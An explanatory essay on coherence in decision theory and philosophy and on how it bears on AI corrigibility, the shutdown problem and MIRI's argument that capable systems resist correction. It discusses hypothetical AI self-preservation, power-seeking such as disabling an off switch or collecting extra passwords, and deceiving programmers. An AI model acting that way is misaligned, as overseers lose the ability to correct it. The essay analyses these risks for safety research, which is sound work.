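# Coherence in Minds and AI Agents, and What It Means for Corrigibility

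## What coherence and corrigibility mean

In the loosest sense, a mind is coherent when its preferences, beliefs and actions fit together. Philosophers and economists have long treated coherence as part of rationality. AI safety researchers have a more practical interest in it. They ask whether being capable makes a mind coherent, and whether being coherent makes it hard to correct. Some answer yes to both, and conclude that a sufficiently capable AI system will by default resist attempts to change it or switch it off. Others reject one of these two claims. Still others hope that a system with limited coherence could carry out a bounded task (one with a limited scope and a clear end, such as proving a single theorem) without seeking power.

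People on all sides of this dispute use "coherent" for several different properties. The most exact comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should follow from what it wants and believes. Most of the arguments about AI use decision theory's vocabulary.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an agent prefers one option to another if it finds that option more desirable or more worth choosing, and is indifferent if it finds the two exactly equal. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while a view popular among economists reduces it to the choice itself, or the disposition to make it. The difference matters for AI systems because anyone can record their choices, but their judgements, if they have any, are much harder to discover.

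A ranking alone leaves out how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. Decision theorists recover the strength by means of lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her either a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, the lottery is worth

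(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4,

and so Bangkok is worth 3/4 too. Numbers of this kind are utilities. The average of an option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, is its expected utility.

These utilities then determine choices she has not yet faced. Suppose one travel agent offers a 60% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Bangkok, and another offers an 85% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The expected utilities are (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.9 and (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.85. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the first offer, although it gives her a smaller chance of her favourite city. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4 and she would make the same choices.

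### The four axioms

Nothing so far explains why anyone's preferences should fit such numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in 1944 with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
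- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Preferences that meet this condition are coherent. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the agent's preferences, so the agent need not calculate expected utilities, and the axioms leave open what it should want. Coherence also applies to beliefs, and Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent who satisfies a longer list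 of axioms can be represented as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, even when nobody tells it the odds.

The axioms have critics. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for ten dollars. Many people deny this, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function over the sums of money produces both choices.

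Completeness is the axiom that matters most for the debate about shutdown. It is not obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. She may have no preference, and adding a small bonus to one side may not give her one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls this a "preferential gap" and distinguishes it from indifference, where any improvement to either option would make her prefer that option. Whether an agent can keep such gaps without ending up worse off is disputed, partly because they might be a way to make an AI agent accept being switched off.

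### The money pump

The standard argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can end up worse off by its own standards. The best-known version concerns preferences that run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. She prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

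Someone hands her a cup with one lump and offers her trades at a penny each. She pays a penny to swap one lump for three, another to swap three for two, and a third to swap two for one. She is back to one lump and three pennies poorer, although she approved of every trade. A hundred rounds cost her three dollars. This requires only that each of her preferences be worth a penny to her.

The obvious reply is that she could think ahead. If she knows there will be three offers, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would bring her back to one lump with less money. She would rather stay with three lumps, so she makes the first swap and stops, and nobody has exploited her.

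Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The drinker again holds one lump. The exploiter first invites her to pay a penny, keep her cup and end the game. If she refuses, she may swap for two lumps and end the game, and if she refuses that too, she may swap for three. This time thinking ahead traps her. She would take three lumps over one at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. The first offer is then a choice between one lump less a penny and two lumps, and she prefers one lump even after paying the penny. She pays for a cup that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

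Gustafsson defends money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Of these, researchers on shutdown contest the completeness pump. Such arguments are called coherence arguments. Their conclusion, as summarized in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), is that an entity whose preferences violate the axioms is liable to lose things it values. AI Impacts adds that this does not mean that advanced AI systems must satisfy the axioms, or that they must be goal-directed.

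### Four senses of coherence

A dispute over one paper in early 2026 showed how differently people were using the word "coherence". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models' mistakes vary from one run to the next, and called this variation incoherence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that this isn't what people normally mean by the word, because a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the plain word had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another commenter thought that many of the forum's regulars were also conflating two notions.

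At least four properties are relevant here. Preference coherence is the one the axioms define. For example, a diner with coherent preferences who ranks fish above pasta and pasta above soup will order fish when the choice is fish or soup.

Orchestration is how well the parts of a mind work together instead of undoing each other's work. A household lacks it when one person turns up the heating while another opens the windows. A commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that Google is plausibly less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is much more capable. The same commenter described learning a textbook's theorems well enough to solve its exercises but without connecting them to anything else. A student who does this gets better at mathematics but becomes, in a way, less coherent.

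Persistence is the ability to keep to one task or aim over a long time, as when a doctoral student finishes a thesis after five years. The usual measure for AI systems is the time horizon, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines as the difficulty of the hardest task a system still completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On a suite of software tasks, the time horizon had risen from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. It measures persistence indirectly, because it counts the hours a human would need rather than the hours the system works, and because a system can fail a long task when one step is too hard, even if it hasn't lost track of the task.

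The remaining sense of coherence concerns error-incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues define as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs instead of from a consistent bias. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning has low error-incoherence, because its error is consistent. Since error-incoherence is a share, it can be high even in a system with very little error. A laboratory balance that is off by a few milligrams, in a random direction each time, has higher error-incoherence than the bathroom scale.

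A system can have one of these properties without another. A program that picks the cheapest flight on a page has perfectly ordered preferences but almost no persistence, since its work ends with one click. The coffee drinker whose preferences about sugar are circular may still spend forty years on a single research programme. A large company can pursue one product for a decade while its departments duplicate and obstruct each other's work. The broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent in its errors but has no aim.

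Therefore, evidence about one property doesn't count as evidence about another without an extra argument. Scattered mistakes do not show that a model's preferences are circular, and a longer time horizon does not show that the model is maximizing a single utility function. Some participants think the extra argument is easy to supply. One commenter on the LessWrong post held that solving new problems takes long chains of inference, that sustaining such a chain is a kind of coherence, and that this is the kind the AI industry is trying to build.

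### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

An AI system is agentic to the extent that it pursues a goal independently. Levine illustrates the range with a thermostat that holds a temperature, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, and a person who chooses goals, revises them, and pursues them for decades. Early chatbots only replied to each prompt, while newer systems can look things up online, write and run programs, and complete long projects.

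A system is easy to correct if it cannot interfere. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, presumably does not know that people could shut it down, and could not stop them if it did. Thornley contrasts MuZero with an agent that has goals, knows about its off switch, and can interfere with the switch. Whether that agent shuts down depends partly on its goals.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced a name for the disposition that developers would like such an agent to have. A corrigible system must at least

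- tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them;
- make no attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They wanted a system with no incentive to violate these conditions. A system that has an incentive to resist but is blocked from doing so does not meet their aim, because a more capable one might find a way that its creators had missed.

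The shutdown problem is one part of this larger problem. Soares and colleagues used it as a simplified model for studying correction in general, and did not expect anyone to fit real agents with literal buttons. Thornley defines it as the problem of designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently.

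The words "or cause" are there because a designer can overcorrect and make an agent value being shut down too highly. Such an agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Competence is on the list because an object that does nothing meets the other two conditions. If developers couldn't have an agent that was both useful and possible to shut down, they might choose the useful one.

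An agent could solve the shutdown problem and still not be corrigible. It might shut down when the button is pressed but lie about the results of its work, or fail to repair a broken button. Definitions of the shutdown problem also vary. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to switch it off.

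An agent might resist correction even if nobody built it to. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012, in a passage that Thorstad quotes. The standard example is staying in operation, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Other candidates are money, computing power and access to other systems. The thesis is about what would help an agent reach its goals, and it is a further claim that the agent will actually pursue those things. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, and that one of them, such as respect for what people want, can give it reason not to.

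The thesis leads people to worry about power-seeking. A system seeks power when it tries to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what its task and permissions call for. A coding agent isn't seeking power when it uses the password its user gave it, but it is if it also collects other passwords in case they become useful. An agent that disables its off switch so that it can finish its task is also seeking power.

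## When a mind counts as coherent: accounts from philosophy

The axioms of expected utility apply to preferences and, in Savage's version, to degrees of belief. People also have intentions, plans and opinions about what they ought to do, and these can clash too. For example, a smoker named Nadia believes she ought to quit. Every Sunday evening she resolves to stop and throws her cigarettes away, and every Monday afternoon she buys another packet. Most people would agree that Nadia is somehow incoherent, but philosophers disagree about how. Some examine the attitudes she has at a single moment. Others argue that nobody could understand her at all without finding her mostly coherent, and others look at how her resolution on Sunday fits with what she does on Monday.

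### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

Philosophers call coherence among attitudes structural rationality. They contrast it with substantive rationality, which means responding well to reasons. Someone who believes in astrology responds badly to the evidence, but her attitudes may fit together perfectly. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that he shouldn't hold both.

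A contented smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless may also be entirely coherent. Nadia is incoherent on Monday afternoon because she believes she ought to quit but doesn't intend to. Philosophers traditionally call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

We can state the requirement Nadia breaks in two ways. Let B stand for "Nadia believes she ought to quit", I for "Nadia intends to quit", and R(…) for "rationality requires that …".

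- Narrow scope: B → R(I)
- Wide scope: R(B → I)

On the narrow version, if Nadia believes that she ought to quit, rationality requires her to intend to quit. On the wide version, which the philosopher John Broome defends, rationality forbids only having the belief without the intention, so Nadia can comply either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. The difference is clearer in Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. The narrow version implies that rationality requires her to intend to do it. Defenders of the narrow version reply that the two ways of complying are not equally good. If Nadia stopped believing that she ought to quit merely because she did not intend to, she would be making excuses.

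Neither version explains what makes a combination incoherent. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that attitudes are jointly incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who becomes fully aware of having them all tends to give one up. In one of his examples, you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know you can only do so by phoning her today, but you don't intend to phone. This can easily happen if you avoid thinking about it. But if you said all of it aloud, you would seem to be joking, and a listener would conclude that you never really intended to tell her. Circular preferences like the coffee drinker's are also incoherent by this test. People can keep them while comparing two options at a time, but feel pressure to revise one when they consider all three together.

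Nadia is a hard case for this test. She can stand outside the shop, fully aware that she ought to quit, and still go in. Worsnip answers that incoherence comes in degrees. People tend to intend what they believe they ought to do, but the tendency is weak enough for other things to block it. In his later book, *Fitting Things Together* (2021), he seems reluctantly willing to accept that akrasia isn't structurally irrational at all. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, counts this against the theory, since many philosophers treat akrasia as a standard example of incoherence.

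### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

In 2005 the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked why anyone should care about coherence as such. People believe things because the evidence supports them, not because they fit their other beliefs. If the evidence goes against one of Ravi's beliefs about tax, he has a reason to drop that belief, and the clash between the two beliefs seems to add nothing. Nadia has excellent reasons to quit smoking, such as protecting her lungs and saving money, but bringing her intentions into line with her opinions doesn't seem to be another. Kolodny thinks pursuing coherence for its own sake would be a kind of fetish.

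Some philosophers suggest that whenever attitudes clash, at least one of them lacks the support of good reasons. They conclude that this lack is the real fault and incoherence is only a symptom of it. But attitudes can clash even when each is fine by itself. Suppose you may go to the supermarket but don't have to, and the only way to get there is by bike. There is nothing wrong with intending to go, with believing that you must cycle to get there, or with not intending to cycle, but the three together are incoherent.

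In *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip replies that incoherence gives us a reason to treat the incoherent combination as off-limits when we deliberate. When Nadia thinks about what to do, her options should not include continuing to believe that she ought to quit while not intending to. Kiesewetter objects that someone could defend grammar in the same way. We often have reason to speak grammatically because we want people to understand us, but few would accept that we have a further, basic reason to do so. He thinks Worsnip has not shown why coherence is different. In a more recent defence, *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026), coherence matters only in combination with other things, such as responding to evidence.

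This dispute matters for AI because a system could respond very well to evidence and reasons without treating its own incoherence as a problem. Anyone who expects capable systems to become coherent needs to show either that incoherence keeps them from achieving some of their goals or that training removes it.

### What a Dutch book reveals

The most obvious cost of incoherence is money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 60% chance she will quit by New Year and a 50% chance she won't. She is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she quits, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets $1 back, losing 10 cents whether or not she quits.

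*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who places the fault in having "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction" rather than in the loss. Nadia values the tickets at $1.10 when she considers them separately and at $1 when she sees that together they amount to a sure dollar. Few people offer such bets, and she could refuse to deal with those who do, but her valuations would be a mistake even if nobody ever offered to sell her the tickets.

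Gustafsson has similarly tried to make the money-pump argument work without an exploiter. If an agent with circular preferences over three options chooses just once from all three, she will prefer another option to whichever one she takes. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers among three. He borrows Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering. Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would look cowardly, but he would rather stay home than visit Rome. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, since nobody will think him a coward for going there.

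Maurice's preferences are not circular if we count staying at home when he could be climbing as a different option from staying at home when he could be in Rome. Broome warns against always redescribing options in this way, because then nobody's preferences would ever be circular and the requirement would rule nothing out. So Lewis's point is most convincing for bets, where the two transactions are clearly the same. With preferences, someone must first decide which options count as the same. Researchers who test AI models for circular preferences must make that decision too, because a model may treat an option differently depending on what else is on offer.

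### Coherence as a condition for having a mind

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett connected coherence to having beliefs and desires at all. On their view, often called interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of by attributing them. Worsnip gives the example of Tim, who wants a beer and walks to the fridge. We can infer that Tim believes there is beer in the fridge only if we assume that his beliefs, desires and actions fit together. Without that assumption, he might just as well believe that the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage.

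If this is right, no mind can be wholly incoherent. If nothing a creature did fitted any set of beliefs and desires, an interpreter would have no grounds for attributing one belief to it instead of another, and according to interpretationists the creature would have no beliefs that could clash. We can see Nadia's weakness of will only because the rest of what she does makes sense. To describe her as weak-willed, we have to suppose that she knows where the shop is and expects the packet she buys to contain cigarettes.

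Worsnip defends the claim that to interpret people, we need only assume that their attitudes tend to fit together when they are aware of them. For example, Tim may have no good reason to drink, and perhaps he ought to be at a child support hearing, but we can still interpret him by assuming only this much coherence. Many readers have taken Davidson to make a stronger claim, that we must assume people believe what is true and want what is good. That seems far too generous to people, and Worsnip doubts that Davidson meant it. Worsnip's weaker claim gives no reason to expect a cleverer mind to be more coherent.

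Dennett's version centres on the intentional stance, his term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that the patterns we find this way are real if they let us describe the facts more briefly than listing every detail would, even if the description gets some details wrong. For example, "She keeps trying to quit and failing" sums up a year of Nadia's purchases, though it will be wrong about a few weeks.

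### A test for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which reacts to its inputs by a rule, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Their informal examples come from Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline because "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". Describing the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

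Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible devices, and G its probability averaged over the possible agents. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (D + G).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chose each move using only what was in front of it and its last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it had the goal of reaching one particular balloon and took the best available step, apart from some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to one. They also favoured the agent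 hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to get to and few simple rules would lead there. Neither hypothesis fitted 100 random moves well.

In another trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon, changed course before reaching it, and went to another. The device hypothesis explained this better if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent hypothesis explained it much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Nadia is rather like the triangle, in that she is bad at pursuing either health or nicotine consistently but quite good at pursuing them in turn. If she switched so often and so regularly that the rule "she smokes after every coffee" predicted nearly everything she did, she would look more like a device.

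Orseau and colleagues accept that their results depend on the observer's assumptions. They supplied the four possible goals themselves, and without some such restriction or penalty the agent hypothesis could fit anything, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the method had been tested only in small grids, and tried a related measure on Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on feedback about one randomly chosen fragment of each text and others on feedback about the whole text. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of maths problems. This is evidence that the difference in training had a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that any of the copies had a goal.

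### Coherence over time

Suppose that when Nadia buys cigarettes on Monday afternoon, she also stops believing that she ought to quit, and that she starts believing it again on Sunday evening. Now her attitudes never clash at any one time, so she is coherent at every moment. But she still never quits, and she spends a good deal of money on cigarettes that she throws away.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains what is wrong by appealing to the purpose of plans. People can't constantly rethink everything, so they settle some questions in advance and work out the details later. A plan is useful only if it is consistent with the person's other plans, leads her to take the necessary steps, and survives small changes of mood. Someone with a dentist's appointment, for example, does not reconsider it every time she feels reluctant. Nadia, however, drops her plan each Monday although she has learned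 nothing new since Sunday. Bratman holds that we have reason to keep our plans in order because doing so is part of governing our own lives. This is also a reply to Kolodny. He accepts that the reason no longer applies when someone is psychologically unable to change the relevant attitudes, as Nadia might be if her addiction were severe enough.

Christine Korsgaard holds that coherence is part of being an agent. A person has many conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so she has to make herself into a single agent by choosing on principles she can stand by. The purchase would be less Nadia's own action than something that happened in her if she simply followed whichever desire was strongest.

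Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe two objections to arguments of this kind. Coherence may not be necessary for the good that is supposed to justify it, since Nadia seems to be as much an agent as anyone else in the queue. It also isn't obvious that everyone always has a reason to want that good. Some philosophers also deny that rationality requires a person's beliefs at one time to fit with her beliefs at another. Anyone who extended this view to intentions would think that Nadia had merely changed her mind. The view affects Lewis's argument as well. On Sunday Nadia would pay to be rid of the cigarettes, and on Monday she pays to have them. These are contradictory opinions about the same thing only if her preferences on the two days have to be consistent with each other.

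### The bearer of coherence in an AI system

With a person, it is usually clear whose attitudes have to fit together. With an AI system, there are several candidates. The trained network is a large set of numbers that normally stays fixed while people use it. A persona is a character that the network produces, such as a polite assistant, though the same network can also write a murderer's lines in a play. A single run lasts from the prompt until the system stops, and includes any notes the system writes for itself along the way. A team of agents consists of many runs, perhaps of different networks, that divide up a task and exchange messages.

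Suppose two runs of the same network recommend opposite treatments for the same patient. If coherence is a property of the network, the network has contradicted itself, but if it is a property of each run, the runs merely disagree and each may be perfectly coherent. The error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured compares different runs of one model, so a high value does not show that any single run is internally inconsistent.

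Requirements on combinations of attitudes don't settle which unit has the attitudes, because they presuppose someone who has them. An interpretationist can choose whichever unit gives the best predictions. For a chatbot this will often be the persona, since "it is trying to be polite" predicts the next reply far better than anything a user could learn from the network's numbers. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, so someone has to draw its boundary before calculating anything. On Bratman's account the fixed network is a poor candidate, because it carries no plan from one run to the next. A run that keeps notes and a team with a shared task list are better candidates. Korsgaard's argument from the single body has little force for a network whose copies can act in many places at once.

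Participants in one online debate about AI risk drew a related distinction between a network and a process that achieves a goal. One doubted that training a network to be capable would make the network itself coherent, but found it more plausible that the process would be. Another argued that tasks, rather than minds, require coherence, and that the longer and more varied a task is, the more the process that carries it out must resemble an agent with that task as its goal. If so, a network could be a collection of unrelated habits and still produce long runs of behavior that are each consistently directed at one aim.

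The choice of bearer also affects what it would take to correct a system. If the unwanted aim exists only in one run, stopping that run is enough. If the aim is in a team's shared files, it can remain after every agent that worked on it has stopped. If it comes from the network's training, it may return in the next run.

### Relative and absolute coherence

The commenter who thought Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees suggested using two terms. Relative coherence is how well a thing's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the thing coordinates in total. An infant can do only a handful of things and directs most of them at getting food and sleep, so it has high relative but low absolute coherence. A string quartet that plays in perfect time has more relative coherence than a symphony orchestra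 whose players don't come in together, but the orchestra has more absolute coherence because it combines far more into one performance.

Nadia buys nicotine patches and cigarettes in the same week, though she could save money by buying only one. Her relative coherence is poor in this part of her life, but her absolute coherence may still be considerable if she also holds down a demanding job and brings up two children.

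A large AI system might likewise waste much of its effort and still be formidable. The same commenter pointed out that a nematode, a tiny worm, may be more coherent in the relative sense than a human being, but other animals are much safer living next to the worm. Someone else in the discussion added that removing incoherence takes effort, and a capable agent may achieve more by putting that effort into its aims. A more intelligent agent could then overpower a more coherent rival without becoming more coherent itself. The commenter offered this as a hypothesis and had no measurements of how much intelligence makes up for a given loss of coherence.

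## The view that capable minds become coherent and coherent minds resist correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that an AI system able to solve very hard problems will by default be coherent, and that a coherent system will by default resist correction. They allow for exceptions, and Yudkowsky thinks that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He worries because nobody has that textbook and the dangerous kind of mind is, in his view, easier to build.

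In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this view with Yudkowsky in a long written conversation moderated by Soares. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one point as his main idea, because he argues about whatever the other person doubts. His points still build on one another. He holds that inconsistent trade-offs waste resources, that hard problems favour minds whose parts work together, that a strong enough plan is dangerous whatever produces it, and that accepting correction goes against what makes such plans work. Some of these claims rest on theorems, some on analogies, and some on forecasts.

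### Inconsistent trade-offs waste resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known example of waste, which Yudkowsky repeats in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, because their preferences form a circle like the coffee drinker's. But an agent can also waste resources without going in circles or being exploited. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible.

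Suppose Robert lets two wards set their own limits on cost per life saved. The heart ward approves anything up to $800,000, and the infection ward rejects anything above $200,000. The heart ward is about to spend $800,000 on a programme that will save one life. The infection ward has turned down three programmes that would each save one life for $250,000. If Robert cancels the heart programme and funds the other three, he saves three lives instead of one and has $50,000 left over. He can make such a swap whenever the wards' limits differ and there are programmes priced in between. If no swap would save more lives, the wards must be acting as if they had agreed on a single limit.

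Robert's original budget was a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy does better in at least one case and never does worse. He can avoid such strategies without having a price per life in mind. He may even find the idea of such a price obscene, and just move money around until no further change would save more lives. An observer could still work out a price, or at least a range, from his choices. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. A single price also fits less exactly when programmes are large, because he may not have enough money left to fund a good one.

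The argument also works for agents that want several things. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. However much she likes oranges, she would have done better to make no trades. Robert could value one child's life as much as five grandparents' lives, but if he uses a different ratio in each decision, he will probably miss a chance to save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

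Yudkowsky extends this to risk with a version of Allais's gambles. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets whichever option a switch is set to, currently the sure million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% gamble, because that gives her a 45% chance of $5 million instead of a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin then lands tails, she pays another penny to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she ends up one penny poorer if the coin lands heads and two pennies poorer if it lands tails.

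This part of the case has the most mathematics behind it. Yudkowsky cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he summarizes as showing that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or performs worse than one that does. He says in a footnote that his own examples are not coherence theorems, only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist.

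The theorems are also conditional. If an agent never wastes anything in the relevant sense, an observer can describe it as maximizing expected utility. The theorems don't establish whether real systems avoid waste, and Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues that a machine much cleverer than we are would waste resources only in ways too subtle for us to notice, so we might as well treat it as coherent. This is a forecast about what people could detect, and a machine could look coherent to us while being far from coherent by its own standards.

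### Hard problems favour parts that work together

An agent might benefit from being coherent without ever becoming so. Ngo asked how much depends on the agent reasoning explicitly about utility functions. Yudkowsky answered that such reasoning may come later, and that training first selects for orchestration by making the system do things so difficult that you have to "stop stepping on your own feet" to do them.

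Yudkowsky gives the example of a trader who trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then exchanges the oranges for four apples. The trader has lost an apple because one part of him undid the work of another. Training that rewards results will tend to remove such habits one after another, even though no part of the system contains a utility function. Yudkowsky sees the same coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself, and in a mathematician whose long chain of thoughts about numbers ends in a true statement about them. The mathematician's brain has no way to check each step against every number, but each step fits the ones next to it, and together they point in one direction, like the photons in a laser.

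When a problem contains many smaller problems, Yudkowsky thinks training is unlikely to teach a system a separate trick for each one, because a learning process will usually find patterns that help with all of them first. Similarly, he says, it is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. His evidence is that natural selection favoured people who could chip flint axes and outwit their neighbours, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear power stations.

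Soares makes a similar point about plans. If you had asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for a detailed plan to save the world, the plan would have included impossible steps, ignored the circumstances, and worked against itself. He thinks a plan for something that hard succeeds only to the extent that it avoids these faults, and that it is consequentialist to the same extent. In this debate, a consequentialist is a system that selects actions or plans by the outcomes they lead to, whether or not it has any views about ethics.

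Yudkowsky also argues that capable systems would be consequentialist. Ngo had suggested that following rules might be just as natural for a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A hunter can work out what to do about a flooded river when she gets there, but a rulebook would need an entry for every river and every flood to do as well. Ngo agreed about the rulebook but still didn't see why "make paperclips" should be a more natural goal for a mind than "be obedient".

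Yudkowsky treats coherence and consequentialism as closely connected, but they are different properties. A currency booth with fixed, consistent exchange rates is coherent, since nobody can make money by trading in circles there, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. A rich enough film studio can set out to finish a film and succeed while wasting half its budget. Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems under heavy pressure to get results having both properties. This is plausible when resources are tight, because waste then reduces what a system can achieve, and less plausible when they are plentiful.

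No theorem shows that training on hard problems produces coherence, and the laser and the cars are only analogies. Soares notes that some of the ways a plan can undermine itself don't look like inconsistent preferences. A plan that relies on a bridge that fell down last year will fail even if its trade-offs are perfect, so the coherence theorems cover only some of what makes plans work.

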